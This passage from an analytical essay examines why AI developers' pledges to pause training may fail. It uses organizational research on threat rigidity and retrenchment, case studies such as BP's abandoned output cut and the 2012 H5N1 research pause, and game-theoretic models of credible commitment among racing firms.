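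The conflict between threat rigidity and prospect theory matters less for AI developers than for most companies. At a newspaper, the familiar option was the cautious one and the new option was the gamble. For a developer, the next training run is both familiar and a gamble, while a long pause would be unfamiliar and bring a certain loss. Rigidity and loss aversion therefore both favor the run. So does escalation, insofar as it is real, because the executives deciding whether to stop have usually already committed the company to paying for the chips. These pressures could be weaker at a company that thinks it is comfortably ahead, because it may see gains to protect, and prospect theory predicts that it would then be cautious.

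#### The threat is a rival

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer with the pledge about biological weapons, learns that a competitor has released a much better model. The threat comes from outside, and Corvane's leaders expect to catch up. Staw and his colleagues predicted unity and central control under these conditions. Corvane's employees rally, a few executives take over the schedule, and the next training run starts early. An evaluator who wants another month to interpret an ambiguous biology test now has fewer people to persuade, but they are busier and less inclined to listen, so the company could neglect its pledge without anyone deciding to.

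If Corvane resembles Gilbert's newspapers, it will redirect money easily, perhaps even to safety research, but keep its habit of training the next model as soon as possible. Asija and Ringov's results are harder to apply. Leading developers face fierce competition and some also have a lot of cash, and these two conditions had opposite effects among the manufacturers.

If Corvane's leaders expected to lose, the theory would predict dissent and looser control. Employees might then argue openly for a pause or leave for the rival.

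#### The threat is the company's own model

Now suppose that Corvane's own tests suggest its newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The theory fits this case less well, because the people in most danger are outside the company. Staw and his colleagues define a threat as something that endangers the organization's own vital interests, and the pause may be the most direct danger to Corvane's.

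An old role-playing exercise in J. Scott Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* gives some idea of what could follow. Groups had to decide what a company should do about a dangerous drug it was selling. None of the 57 groups in the ordinary version would take the drug off the market, and 79 percent took active steps to prevent its removal. When Armstrong described this decision in a questionnaire, 97 percent of respondents called it irresponsible. The players were not real directors and no patient was at risk, so the results may be a poor guide to how often companies do this. But the gap between the players and the respondents suggests that the role produced the decision, rather than unusual callousness. Corvane's executives might likewise see the danger clearly if the model belonged to another company.

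They might instead accept that the model is dangerous and that this is their own failure. Then the second half of the theory applies, so control should loosen and dissent should appear. That could help, since employees would be more likely to voice doubts. It could also make a pause harder to carry out, because someone needs the authority to order it and keep it in force. Even then, Corvane would turn to a familiar technical remedy, such as retraining the model or building a safer successor, and the people proposing this could be right. If more training has fixed similar faults before, this is the kind of small change in which falling back on a proven response makes sense.

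Corvane's leaders could also recast the threat from their own model as a threat from a rival. They might reason that if they can build such a system, a less careful rival will soon build one too, which is close to the competitive argument for dropping a pledge. This reasoning may be correct, but according to the theory, it would replace a threat that encourages dissent with one that unites the staff behind the next training run.

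The evidence about a model is often ambiguous, and George and colleagues predict that leaders who can't tell what kind of threat they face will take substantive and symbolic actions at once, with little connection between them. Corvane might publish stricter safety rules in the same week that it starts a larger training run, and outsiders would see the rules first.

#### Making a stop familiar

Practice could change an organization's best-learned response. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that certain kinds of preparation can make responses to threat less rigid. Their examples include crew resource management, which is aviation training in teamwork and communication. A developer could similarly rehearse halting a training run, with named people authorized to order the halt and a plan for what everyone does next. Each rehearsal would use some computing time.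 It is uncertain whether practicing a one-day stop would make a six-month stop easier, because the longer pause threatens income and careers and the drill does not.

Researchers with access to a developer's internal records could test much of this. They could compare decisions made in the weeks after a rival's major release with those made in quieter weeks. If threat rigidity is occurring, fewer people should take part in decisions after the release, and safety reviewers' objections should change fewer decisions. The researchers could also look at the weeks after a worrying result from the company's own model. The theory predicts more open disagreement in those weeks if managers blame themselves, and less if they blame the competition.

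## How organizations shrink, by force and by choice

Most organizations that shrink do so because they are running out of money. Researchers have studied this for decades, mainly to learn whether it helps. A pause commitment would require an AI developer to shrink while it could still afford to carry on. Far fewer organizations do this, and the evidence about them comes mostly from single cases.

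### Retrench, then recover

A company turns around when it recovers from a decline that threatened its existence. In the standard two-stage model, managers first retrench to stop the losses, then choose a way to grow again. A struggling furniture maker might close a plant and sell off stock to pay its bank, then decide whether to make the same furniture more cheaply or move into something else. *The role of top management teams in formulating and implementing turnaround strategies* (Lohrke, Bedeian and Palmer, 2004) suggests that this choice should depend on what went wrong. Greater efficiency may be enough for a company caught in a recession, but a company whose strategy no longer fits its market may need a new strategy.

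Robbins and Pearce (1992), in *Turnaround*, tested the model on 32 American textile firms that had tried to recover. They concluded that retrenchment was integral to success, and a year later they argued that every turnaround starts with it. Barker and Mone (1994), in *Retrenchment*, re-examined the same firms and found little evidence for this. They proposed instead that shrinking might be a consequence of decline rather than a cause of recovery.

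The measures in this research make it hard to tell forced shrinkage from voluntary shrinkage. A company counts as retrenching when its costs or assets fall, and its assets include cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills as well as plant and equipment. A textile mill that loses a third of its customers will soon have fewer unpaid customer bills and less cotton in the warehouse, even though nobody decided to shrink. The firms hit hardest by a downturn can therefore appear to have chosen the deepest cuts.

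They also have the most room to improve. If one mill's return on investment falls from 10 percent to −10 percent and then recovers to zero, it gains 10 points. If another's falls from 8 percent to 4 and then rises to 6, it gains only 2. The first mill looks more successful because it improved more, but it still earns nothing. Barker and Mone criticized earlier work for measuring improvement while ignoring the level a firm had reached.

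Morrow, Johnson and Busenitz (2004), in *The Effects of Cost and Asset Retrenchment on Firm Performance*, tried to avoid both problems. They studied 412 manufacturers whose returns had fallen for at least three years, included only those that had announced cuts publicly, and compared each firm's returns with its industry's average. The results depended on the industry. In mature industries, cutting costs and shedding assets were each associated with better performance. In declining industries, cutting costs was associated with better returns and shedding assets with worse ones, perhaps because few buyers wanted the equipment. In growing industries, shedding assets was associated with better performance, and cutting costs made no clear difference.

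Morrow and colleagues had expected cost cuts to hurt companies in growing industries, since a company that spends less on research while its rivals spend more should fall behind. They expected asset sales to help because growing rivals would pay well for the equipment. An AI developer could probably sell or rent out its chips too, but other developers might then train models on them, so a pause financed this way would slow one company more than it slowed the field.

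All 412 firms had cut something, so the study can't show how they would have done without any cuts. Morrow and colleagues also dropped the five firms in "hyper-growth" industries, the ones most like today's frontier developers, because five were too few to analyze. Sales in those industries were rising by about 33 percent a year after inflation.

Retrenchment looks no more dependable elsewhere. In *Some Recommendations For Improved Research*, Pandit (2000) collected five estimates of the share of declining firms that recover. They ranged from about 10 to 33 percent, though the studies defined decline and recovery differently. *SME insolvency bankruptcy and survival* reports that among insolvent small companies in Spain, cutting staff and inventory was associated with liquidation, and only cutting debt was associated with survival. *Corporate distress and turnaround*, a review of 276 works,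 reports contradictory findings on layoffs and concludes that cost cuts alone are often not enough.

### Who starts the recovery

Recovery often begins with somebody new. *turnaround strategy*, a reference article, reproduces figures from a study of "sharpbenders", companies whose performance improved sharply after a decline. A new chief executive helped to trigger the change at 55 percent of them, and intervention by an outside body did so at 30 percent. Managers' own recognition of the problem was a trigger at only 35 percent. (A company could have several triggers.)

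Lohrke and colleagues describe two declining American railroads, the Chicago and Northwestern and the Rock Island, whose managers at first blamed forces they could not control, such as competition from trucks and federal regulation. The Chicago and Northwestern survived after a new chief executive turned to internal problems such as poor productivity, but the Rock Island failed.

New leaders do not always help, though. In a later study that Lohrke and colleagues cite, Barker and Mone found that decline alone did not make firms rigid. Rigidity was more likely in firms that were small, short of cash, or led by a new chief executive whose predecessor the board had forced out.

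Leaders who want to retrench may also need other people's consent. *Corporate Governance and Financial Constraints on Strategic Turnarounds* (Filatotchev and Toms, 2006) extends the two-stage model with another stage, in which the company's owners and creditors have to agree, and conflicts among them can block the plan. At an AI developer, these parties would presumably include the cloud companies it has promised to pay for years ahead.

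### When the best people leave first

A shrinking company may lose the people it most wants to keep. Bedeian and Armenakis (1998), in *The cesspool syndrome*, explain how these departures can deepen the decline. The most capable employees have the best offers elsewhere, so they tend to leave first. Weaker managers then gain influence, and some of them discourage the hiring of bright candidates who might show them up. If the people who left have joined a competitor, the company loses their skills and a rival gains them. Bedeian and Armenakis cite a survey of 406 restructured companies in which one in five reported losing the wrong people.

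A sensible cut can backfire. Say a hypothetical company has 100 employees, who cost $10 million a year, and an income of $9 million, so it loses $1 million. Twenty employees bring in half the income. The company lays off ten of the other eighty, which should reduce the loss to about $560,000. But the layoffs alarm five of the top twenty, who resign, and the loss grows to about $1.2 million. Managers now have a stronger case for a second round of layoffs than they had for the first.

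Bedeian and Armenakis based the idea on twelve years of watching and working with troubled organizations, but did not test it. Lohrke and colleagues report some statistical support from a study by Hambrick and D'Aveni. In that study, companies that went bankrupt had fewer top managers with financial backgrounds than similar healthy companies, and the gap widened as bankruptcy approached.

Bedeian and Armenakis limited their account to companies that downsize in response to decline. They left out companies that downsize voluntarily, so applying their account to a pause extends it beyond the cases they covered.

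### New York City after 1975

Cutbacks can also improve an organization. Levine and other theorists had argued that organizations need slack (more resources than they strictly require) because managers use it to win over opponents of change. In 1975 New York City could not pay its bills, and its elected leaders gave way to a coalition of state officials and local business and labor leaders. Brecher and Horton (1985) argue in *Retrenchment and Recovery* that the city's management then improved while money was short, contrary to what the theory predicts.

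Refuse collection is their best example. Between 1978 and 1981, its budget fell by more than a fifth after inflation, but the share of scheduled collections that crews missed also fell, from 8.4 to 2.6 percent. New trucks needed two workers instead of three. Over the same years, spending on public transit rose 7 percent after inflation, but on-time performance dropped from 96 to 90 percent. In 1975 the city did not know how many people it employed, but it later began to project its staffing four years ahead.

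Brecher and Horton acknowledge that many other services got worse. Arrests fell by 19 percent between 1975 and 1979, and the share of streets that monitors rated acceptably clean fell from 72 to 55 percent. The sanitation department succeeded with refuse partly by moving workers off street cleaning, which left the streets dirtier. The fire department responded faster on a smaller budget, but it had fewer fires to attend as the population shrank.

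New York had an advantage over companies because no rival could take over its refuse collection while it reorganized. Its officials also did not choose to contract, and did so only after lenders had cut the city off. The case is good evidence that people can manage a contraction well once they have no alternative.

### BP's plan to produce less oil

In August 2020 the British oil company BP, led by Bernard Looney, announced a plan to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent from its 2019 level by 2030. According to the energy newsletter MEES, output would fall from 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day to 1.5 million. BP would expand in renewable energy at the same time, so it was planning to shrink its main activity rather than the whole company. An AI developer that stopped training models but kept selling its existing ones would be doing something similar.

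The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and on the day BP set the target, it reported a quarterly loss of $16.8 billion and halved its dividend. But nothing forced it to plan such a large reduction, and none of its main rivals, which faced the same slump, planned one as large.

Then oil became profitable again. In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BP reported a record annual profit of almost $28 billion and reduced the planned cut to 25 percent, which would leave production at about 2 million barrels a day in 2030. Looney, who was still in charge, said the world needed secure and affordable energy as well as cleaner energy. He lost his job over his personal conduct later that year, as Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* recounts, so his departure can't explain why BP first weakened the plan.

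His successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned it in February 2025. BP now aimed to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It also cut its planned spending on the energy transition by more than $5 billion a year, according to Al Jazeera's *BP drops climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas*. Auchincloss said the move to renewable energy had been slower than expected. BP's announcement, reprinted in KeyFacts Energy's *bp Announces Fundamental Reset Strategy* (2025), emphasized cash flow, returns and long-term shareholder value. Jack and Masud (2025) report in *BP drops renewable energy targets and shifts back to fossil fuels* that some investors, unhappy with BP's profits, had been pressing the company. Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for demanding changes at companies, took a stake that month.

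BP may have been right about the energy transition, but it gave up its promise to produce less oil while demand was strong, which is when the promise mattered. Such a promise restricts a company very little if demand is disappearing anyway.

BP did shrink somewhat. Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025) puts its 2024 output at 2.36 million barrels a day, about 9 percent below 2019, and the new target is also below the 2019 level. BP kept the small reduction it had already made but dropped the large one it had planned. Even the full reduction might have helped the climate less than it seemed likely to, because an oil company can lower its output by selling fields to another company that keeps pumping.

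Reversing course was also expensive. In October 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn in pivot from green* (Norman, 2026) reported that BP expected to write down assets by up to $4.5 billion after retreating from its green targets. Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, inherited the oil-and-gas strategy and planned to present her own in December, according to *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (Morningstar, 2026).

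### Foundations that closed on schedule

Some charitable foundations have planned their own closure and carried it out. Charles Feeney gave nearly all of his fortune from duty-free shops to the Atlantic Philanthropies, which he founded in 1982. In 2002 the board decided to spend the whole endowment and close by 2020. Atlantic committed its last grants in 2016, having given away about $8 billion, and Feeney signed the papers to dissolve it in September 2020. Nothing had forced it to close, since a foundation that size could have kept operating on its investment income indefinitely.

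Feeney lived to see his plan through, but other founders had to rely on people who outlived them. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, required the trustees of his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years early. The industrialist John M. Olin worried that later trustees would use his money for causes he opposed, so he wanted his foundation to close while people who shared his views still ran it. The trustees closed it in 2005, 23 years after he died, and gave up influential positions by doing so.

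Research on decline seldom covers planned contractions like these. Closing was easier for the foundations than it would be for a company, because a foundation has no shareholders or paying customers, and no competitor gains when it closes. Closing was also part of the founders' goal. Feeney believed in giving money away during his lifetime, and every large grant served that aim while bringing his foundation closer to closing.

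Famous closures are a biased sample too, since a foundation that quietly dropped a plan to close would attract little attention.

### A year without one kind of flu experiment

The closest precedent for pausing dangerous research comes from virology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Critics feared that an accident or a copycat could start a pandemic, and an American advisory board urged journals to leave out key details of the work.

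In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, published a letter announcing a voluntary 60-day pause on any work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would continue their other research. When the 60 days ran out, governments had not settled on rules for the experiments, and the researchers extended the pause.

The research pause lasted about a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over. They said they had used the time to explain the work's benefits and safety measures, and that governments had been able to review their policies. They added that nobody should resume work in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions. At the time, this applied to the United States and to US-funded laboratories elsewhere.

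The researchers stopped for six times as long as they had promised, but there are reasons not to make too much of this. They had already completed the experiments that caused the alarm, and both teams published their results during the pause. They also had good reason to think that governments would impose harsher restrictions if they refused, and they decided for themselves when to resume. The American government evidently still considered the matter open. In October 2014 it stopped funding a wider range of such experiments, and it did not resume until December 2017.

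### Why BP's plan failed and the others held

| | BP's output cut | Atlantic Philanthropies | H5N1 pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Could supply the oil instead | None that gained from its closing | Leading researchers joined the pause |
| Investors | Some pressed for higher profits | None | None, but much of the work relied on public funding |
| End date | Target for 2030, weakened and then dropped | Closure by 2020, which it met | 60 days, extended to about a year |
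| Money | Renewables were supposed to replace oil income | The endowment covered the whole plan | A short pause needed little |
| Who could commit | Executives and directors, whose successors could undo it | The founder and a small board | 39 researchers, acting together |

Three cases can't isolate the effect of five conditions, but they do show that a fixed date was not enough, because BP had one. Atlantic differed from BP in that it could not take back the grants it made before its date, so each year of spending made it harder to stay open. BP had most of its reduction still to make, and its target became harder to reach the longer it delayed.

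A small group with the power to decide was not enough either. BP's leaders could commit the whole company in 2020, and the same power let them change the plan in 2023. They answered to shareholders who could sell their shares or push for new management. At Atlantic, the people who could have reversed the decision still wanted the result.

Atlantic needed reserves because it had to pay for years of work without bringing in new funds. The flu researchers hardly needed them, since they expected to stop one part of their work for two months. Reserves would matter a great deal to an AI developer that promised to wait for safeguards nobody had invented yet.

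Pressure from rivals and investors fits the pattern best, since only BP, of the three, faced both competitors who could take its place and shareholders who wanted it to compete. The cases don't show which did more damage. Frontier developers generally face both. But there are only a few of them, just as only a few leading laboratories worked on H5N1 transmission, so a joint pause may be easier to keep than one company's promise to stop alone.

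### How much carries over to a growing company

Much of the turnaround research, including Robbins and Pearce's, is about whether shrinking restores profits. An AI developer would pause to reduce a danger, and could succeed at that while earning less. The low recovery rates that Pandit collected are also a poor forecast for a pause, because those companies were already in trouble when they began to shrink. A growing developer could choose when to pause, prepare its staff and pay them throughout. If Cameron, Whetten and Kim's finding about growing colleges applies, the developer would also start with better morale and less internal conflict.

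The loss of able staff applies better to a pause, because it depends on people's options elsewhere, not on whether their employer is losing money. Researchers who joined a company to train frontier models could leave for a rival that was still training them. The company would then suffer Bedeian and Armenakis's double loss, and the pause might speed up a less careful competitor. But a rich company can pay people to stay, and some employees would think better of an employer that kept its word. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the length of the pause. Few people would resign over a six-week pause, but an ambitious researcher would have little reason to wait out one with no end date.

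In one respect, a growing company finds it harder to contract than a failing one, because the failing company eventually has no choice. New York's officials changed their habits when nobody would lend to the city, and many of the sharpbenders changed direction only after a new chief executive arrived or outsiders stepped in. An AI developer with rising revenue and willing investors may never face that kind of pressure, so its leaders would have to stop because of a forecast. The laws on military base closures and bank wind-down plans impose outside pressure for similar reasons.

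BP is therefore a better guide than the textile mills, although it is only one company and oil is a much older business than AI. Its plan looked affordable when oil was cheap and became expensive once oil was profitable. An AI developer's commitment is likely to become more expensive as its models get closer to triggering it. If Corvane, the invented developer, builds a model capable enough in biology to help a novice make a weapon, the same model may well be worth a great deal to drug companies. Corvane would then have to keep its promise just as its investors were learning how much the model could earn.

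## What makes a promise to stop credible

BP's leaders may well have meant their 2020 promise to cut output. Three years later, keeping it would have cost them much more than they had expected, and nothing obliged them to do so. Economists have a general explanation for why sincere promises fail, and it applies even when nothing unexpected happens after the promise is made.

### A plan that is best only in advance

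A government may announce the best plan available and then prefer to do something else when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. The government doesn't want houses there, so it says it will never build dams to protect them. But people can see that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood, so they build there anyway and the government then builds the dams.

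Patents have the same structure. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, everyone but the inventor would be better off if anybody could copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would always cancel the patent, and people would soon stop inventing.

Kydland and Prescott use a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second, so the best plan accounts for how the later policy affects the earlier behavior. By the second period, people have already acted, so a government choosing freely ignores that effect. The plan and the later choice agree only if expectations didn't influence people or that influence didn't matter.

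This can happen even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil," as Kydland and Prescott put it, and even when citizens all want the same things. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households.

A pause commitment has the same weakness. Corvane benefits as soon as it publishes its pledge. Cautious researchers may take jobs there, legislators may put off a stricter law, and a rival may feel less hurried. When a test result later requires a pause, Corvane already has most of these benefits, and pausing seems only to hurt the company. Kydland and Prescott described a government that wanted what the public wanted, but a company's interests may differ from the public's from the start, which gives outsiders another reason to doubt its pledge.

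### Giving up options, posting hostages and appointing a judge

One remedy is to remove the option that will later be tempting. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling describes a Yale rule that instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure to do so. Most of the essay concerns bargainers who bind themselves to get a better price, but Schelling observed that promises also require the power to bind oneself. For example, a corporation's "right" to be sued helps it borrow, because lenders can take it to court if it doesn't repay. An AI developer could similarly bind itself by letting an outside party control access to its training cluster during a pause.

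Another remedy is for the promiser to put up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks the promise. Economists call this a hostage, after the people whom rulers once exchanged to guarantee treaties. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between companies. He distinguished commitments that support cooperation from threats that serve rivalry, and observed that both occur mainly alongside specialized investments that are hard to reverse.

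Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, describes an employer who pays for a worker's training and worries that the worker will then leave. The worker can sign a contract to repay part of the cost on leaving, or buy a house near the job, which makes leaving expensive. Both discourage leaving, but only the contract compensates the employer if it happens. Buying the house may also suggest to the employer that the worker plans to stay, since someone who expected a better offer elsewhere would hesitate to buy.

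A forfeit makes a promise credible only to the extent that its recipient is unwilling to waive it. Schelling illustrated this with a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller now has to believe that he won't go higher, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if Corvane promised to pay a penalty to the cloud company that rents it chips, the cloud company might waive it, because it earns more when Corvane trains.

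A company can also make a promise to stop more credible by letting somebody else decide whether to stop. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Whoever decides for the company likewise needs their own reason to act. Members of a safety committee have a fairly good reason not to order a stop if the chief executive can dismiss them.

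### When keeping the promise pays

A simple condition shows how these remedies work. Let G be what pausing costs the company, L what the company loses if others see it break its promise, and q the chance that they recognize a breach as a breach. Keeping the promise costs G. Breaking it costs L with probability q, or q × L on average. A company that cares only about its own interests therefore keeps the promise when

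q × L ≥ G

The simplest model in Raub is the special case where q is 1, so the hostage must be worth more to the promiser than the gain from breaking the promise.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pausing would cost Corvane $10 billion and a recognized breach would cost it $15 billion. If the trigger is clear and q is 0.9, a breach costs $13.5 billion on average, so Corvane pauses. If the trigger is ambiguous and q is 0.4, a breach costs only $6 billion on average, so Corvane keeps training. With these values of G and L, the promise holds only when outsiders would recognize at least two-thirds of breaches.

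Vague wording lowers q. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not said how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. Schelling reports that the scheme therefore "suffered from implausibility". Corvane's pledge to pause if a model could "substantially" help a novice has much the same problem.

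Secrecy also lowers q. A reputation can support a promise only if people learn both what was promised and what happened. This is a serious problem for promises about models that a company uses internally.

So far Corvane could only pause or break its promise, but its pledge also lets it amend the policy. Suppose amending it brings a loss of 5 from criticism and reduced trust. That is plausibly less than the loss from a recognized breach, because the company announces the change openly and can give a respectable reason for it. Even with a clear trigger, Corvane would lose 10 by pausing, 13.5 by breaking the promise and 5 by amending the policy, so it amends. The promise holds only if pausing brings the smallest loss of the three.

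The table starts from the ambiguous promise, with q at 0.4, and gives the change that each remedy would have to make.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the promise would need |
|---|---|---|
| An outside judge of the trigger | Raises q | q of at least 0.67 |
| A forfeit | Raises L | L of at least 25 |
| Money set aside for a pause | Lowers G | G of 6 or less |
| Limits on amendment | Make amending dearer or impossible | An amendment that costs at least as much as pausing |

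None of the first three changes is enough while Corvane can still amend the promise for 5. Limiting amendments isn't enough by itself either, because Corvane could then go back to quietly breaking the promise for 6. Corvane has to rule out both amending and breaking it. Giving up the option to train at all would do this more thoroughly, since Corvane would have no alternative to compare with stopping.

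Setting money aside for a pause lowers G only if Corvane can use the money during a pause and at no other time, for example through a trust that pays salaries and chip leases while training is stopped. If Corvane just holds a lot of cash, spending it during a pause is still a loss, because the cash could have gone to something else.

Raub also points out that simple models ignore the chance of things going wrong through bad luck. Corvane might pause honestly and still be accused of training, perhaps because outsiders see its chips running. If the chance of this is p, a company that keeps its promise gives up G and has an expected loss of p × L, so the condition becomes (q − p) × L ≥ G. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.3, the left side is 9, which is less than G, so the promise is not credible. An outside judge therefore has to be able to confirm that a company has paused, as well as detect when it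 hasn't.

### What a close rival does to the sum

A rival mostly affects G. Say a six-month pause costs Corvane 10 when its nearest competitor is a year behind, because the main loss is delayed income. If the competitor is only a month behind, some customers will switch and won't come back. The same pause might then cost 18, and even the clear trigger's 13.5 would not be enough. Corvane could write its pledge while it is far ahead and have to keep it after its lead has shrunk.

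*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race toward superintelligence or pause, and treats the distance between them as essential. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

If the rival stops too, G falls again. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

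### Models of developers that could slow down

Several papers from 2026 use game theory to study what makes a promise to stop credible. They look for equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody can do better for themselves by changing only their own choice.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that care only about profit. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop as well.

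Delay weakens this reasoning. While the news travels, the firm that stopped falls behind, and it still faces the danger because its rival is still developing. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In an example with constant risk, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how fast news must travel to rule this out:

minimum speed of news = rα / (λ − α + β)

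Here r is how heavily the firms discount the future, α is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how quickly its rival's progress reduces it, and λ is the risk of disaster. The firms need faster news when progress is more profitable, but can manage with slower news when the technology is more dangerous, because racing is then worth less to them.

In the next version of the model, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have a lot, two rational firms very probably stop. At levels of trust in between, they might stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.

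Better monitoring can make an agreement collapse when trust is at middling levels. If each firm learns sooner whether the other has stopped, it loses less by waiting past the agreed date for proof, and both may wait. If the news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again. So raising q a little doesn't always help when two promises depend on each other.

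Most pauses are reversible, which makes the second model more realistic. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from a full stop to a flat-out race and change it whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, between zero and the firms' top speed of one. Disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The result depends on the level of risk:

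- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Above (1 − g)α, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is.
- Between the two, either can happen.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Two tied firms that keep pace with safety forever would each earn 0.40 per unit of their starting profit, compared with about 0.34 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 if it slowed down while its rival raced, and 0.3448 if it raced too. It therefore races for a gain of 1.5 percent, even though both firms would prefer the slowdown.

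In this model, the penalty for speeding up is not a fine or a damaged reputation but the loss of the rival's restraint, because the rival then races forever. That loss serves as L, and it deters a firm only if the rival finds out in time. At low risk, the slowdown fails even if the firms are fully open. At middling risk, when firms can hide new AI systems until release, it survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten that delay.

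Both papers assume that the firms know how dangerous the technology is. That is a large assumption, given how ambiguous Anthropic found its own biology tests. Two firms that underestimate the danger could race even where the model, given the true risk, predicts restraint.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a 36-month pause between two countries rather than companies, and examines when a country would respond to a breach by restarting its own development. In its baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. The outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both pause, 1.0 to each if both race, and 3.2 to a country that races while the other pauses. By the same arithmetic, the country still pausing gets 0.6. It would get 1.0 by restarting, so its threat to restart is credible.

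These payoffs fit the simple condition. A party that keeps the agreement forgoes 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5), and one caught cheating loses 2.2 (3.2 − 1.0). If detection comes early enough for the other side to respond fully, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent. That threshold is encouragingly low, but the payoffs are illustrative and, according to the paper, no evidence guides the main ones.

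*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) considers any number of developers, each deciding how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable, and assumes that they devote half when racing. Adding developers can reduce each one's share, but the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, none can gain a lead, so they slow to the pace they would choose jointly. In the terms used above, sharing lowers G. It would also give the findings to people who might misuse them, which makes it an awkward remedy for a company worried about biological weapons.

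### What the condition leaves out

Some leaders care about the harm itself. If Corvane's leaders would give up 5 to avoid contributing to an attack, their net loss from pausing is 5 instead of 10, and even the ambiguous trigger's 6 is enough to stop them from breaking the promise. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took account of losses to society. But leaders can also care about what a less careful rival would do with the lead. That concern raises G, and it may be strongest in the people who worry most about AI.

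Employees affect both sides of the condition. Those who joined because of the pledge may resign if the company breaks it, which raises L. They also see the test results, so they can recognize a breach that outsiders would miss. But departures during a long pause raise G.

G for the same pause may also differ within a company, for example between the head of safety, the head of sales and a director with a large shareholding. Whether Corvane keeps its promise then depends on which of them has the final say when the trigger occurs, and its pledge doesn't specify this. A dissenting minority can still matter, because one member willing to speak publicly raises q for everyone.

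Finally, the condition assumes that leaders see their situation clearly. The superintendents who rejected their own enrollment figures would not have thought they were breaking a promise, whatever the penalty. A large forfeit could even make denial more likely. If Corvane's managers decide whether the trigger has occurred, each increase in L gives them more reason to conclude that it hasn't. Forfeits therefore work best when someone else makes that decision.

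### The case for staying free to change course

A rule written early may later require the wrong action. In 2023 a developer could have promised not to pretrain a model above a certain size. After developers shifted toward post-training, that rule might stop harmless projects and allow dangerous ones. Anthropic gave similar reasons, among others, when it dropped its own pause commitment.

Kydland and Prescott showed that a policymaker with a free hand can do worse than one bound by a rule, because people respond to the policy they expect. Economists had long thought otherwise, as Fischer recalled in a 1988 paper on monetary rules, because a policymaker without a rule could always adopt whatever good policy the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott also thought that simple, steady policies are safer than constant adjustment when policymakers understand the economy poorly. But steadiness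 is easier to define for the money supply than for AI, whose abilities and tests change every few months.

Whether a strict rule is better than leaving the company free to decide depends on how the company would use that freedom. Suppose one in ten models that trigger a pause is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 200, and pausing causes a loss of 10. Under a strict rule, the loss is always 10. Without the rule, the average loss would be 1 if the company could identify the dangerous models and paused only for those, and 20 if it never paused. With these invented numbers, the rule is better unless the company has more than about a 53 percent chance of using its freedom well. Freedom would be less useful if even honest experts could not tell which models were dangerous.

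The ability to make binding commitments can also do harm, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes it as "dual-use". A developer that could make any promise credible could promise never to slow down, forcing its rivals to either give way or join a dangerous race. Schelling warned that two parties who bind themselves to incompatible positions can end up deadlocked.

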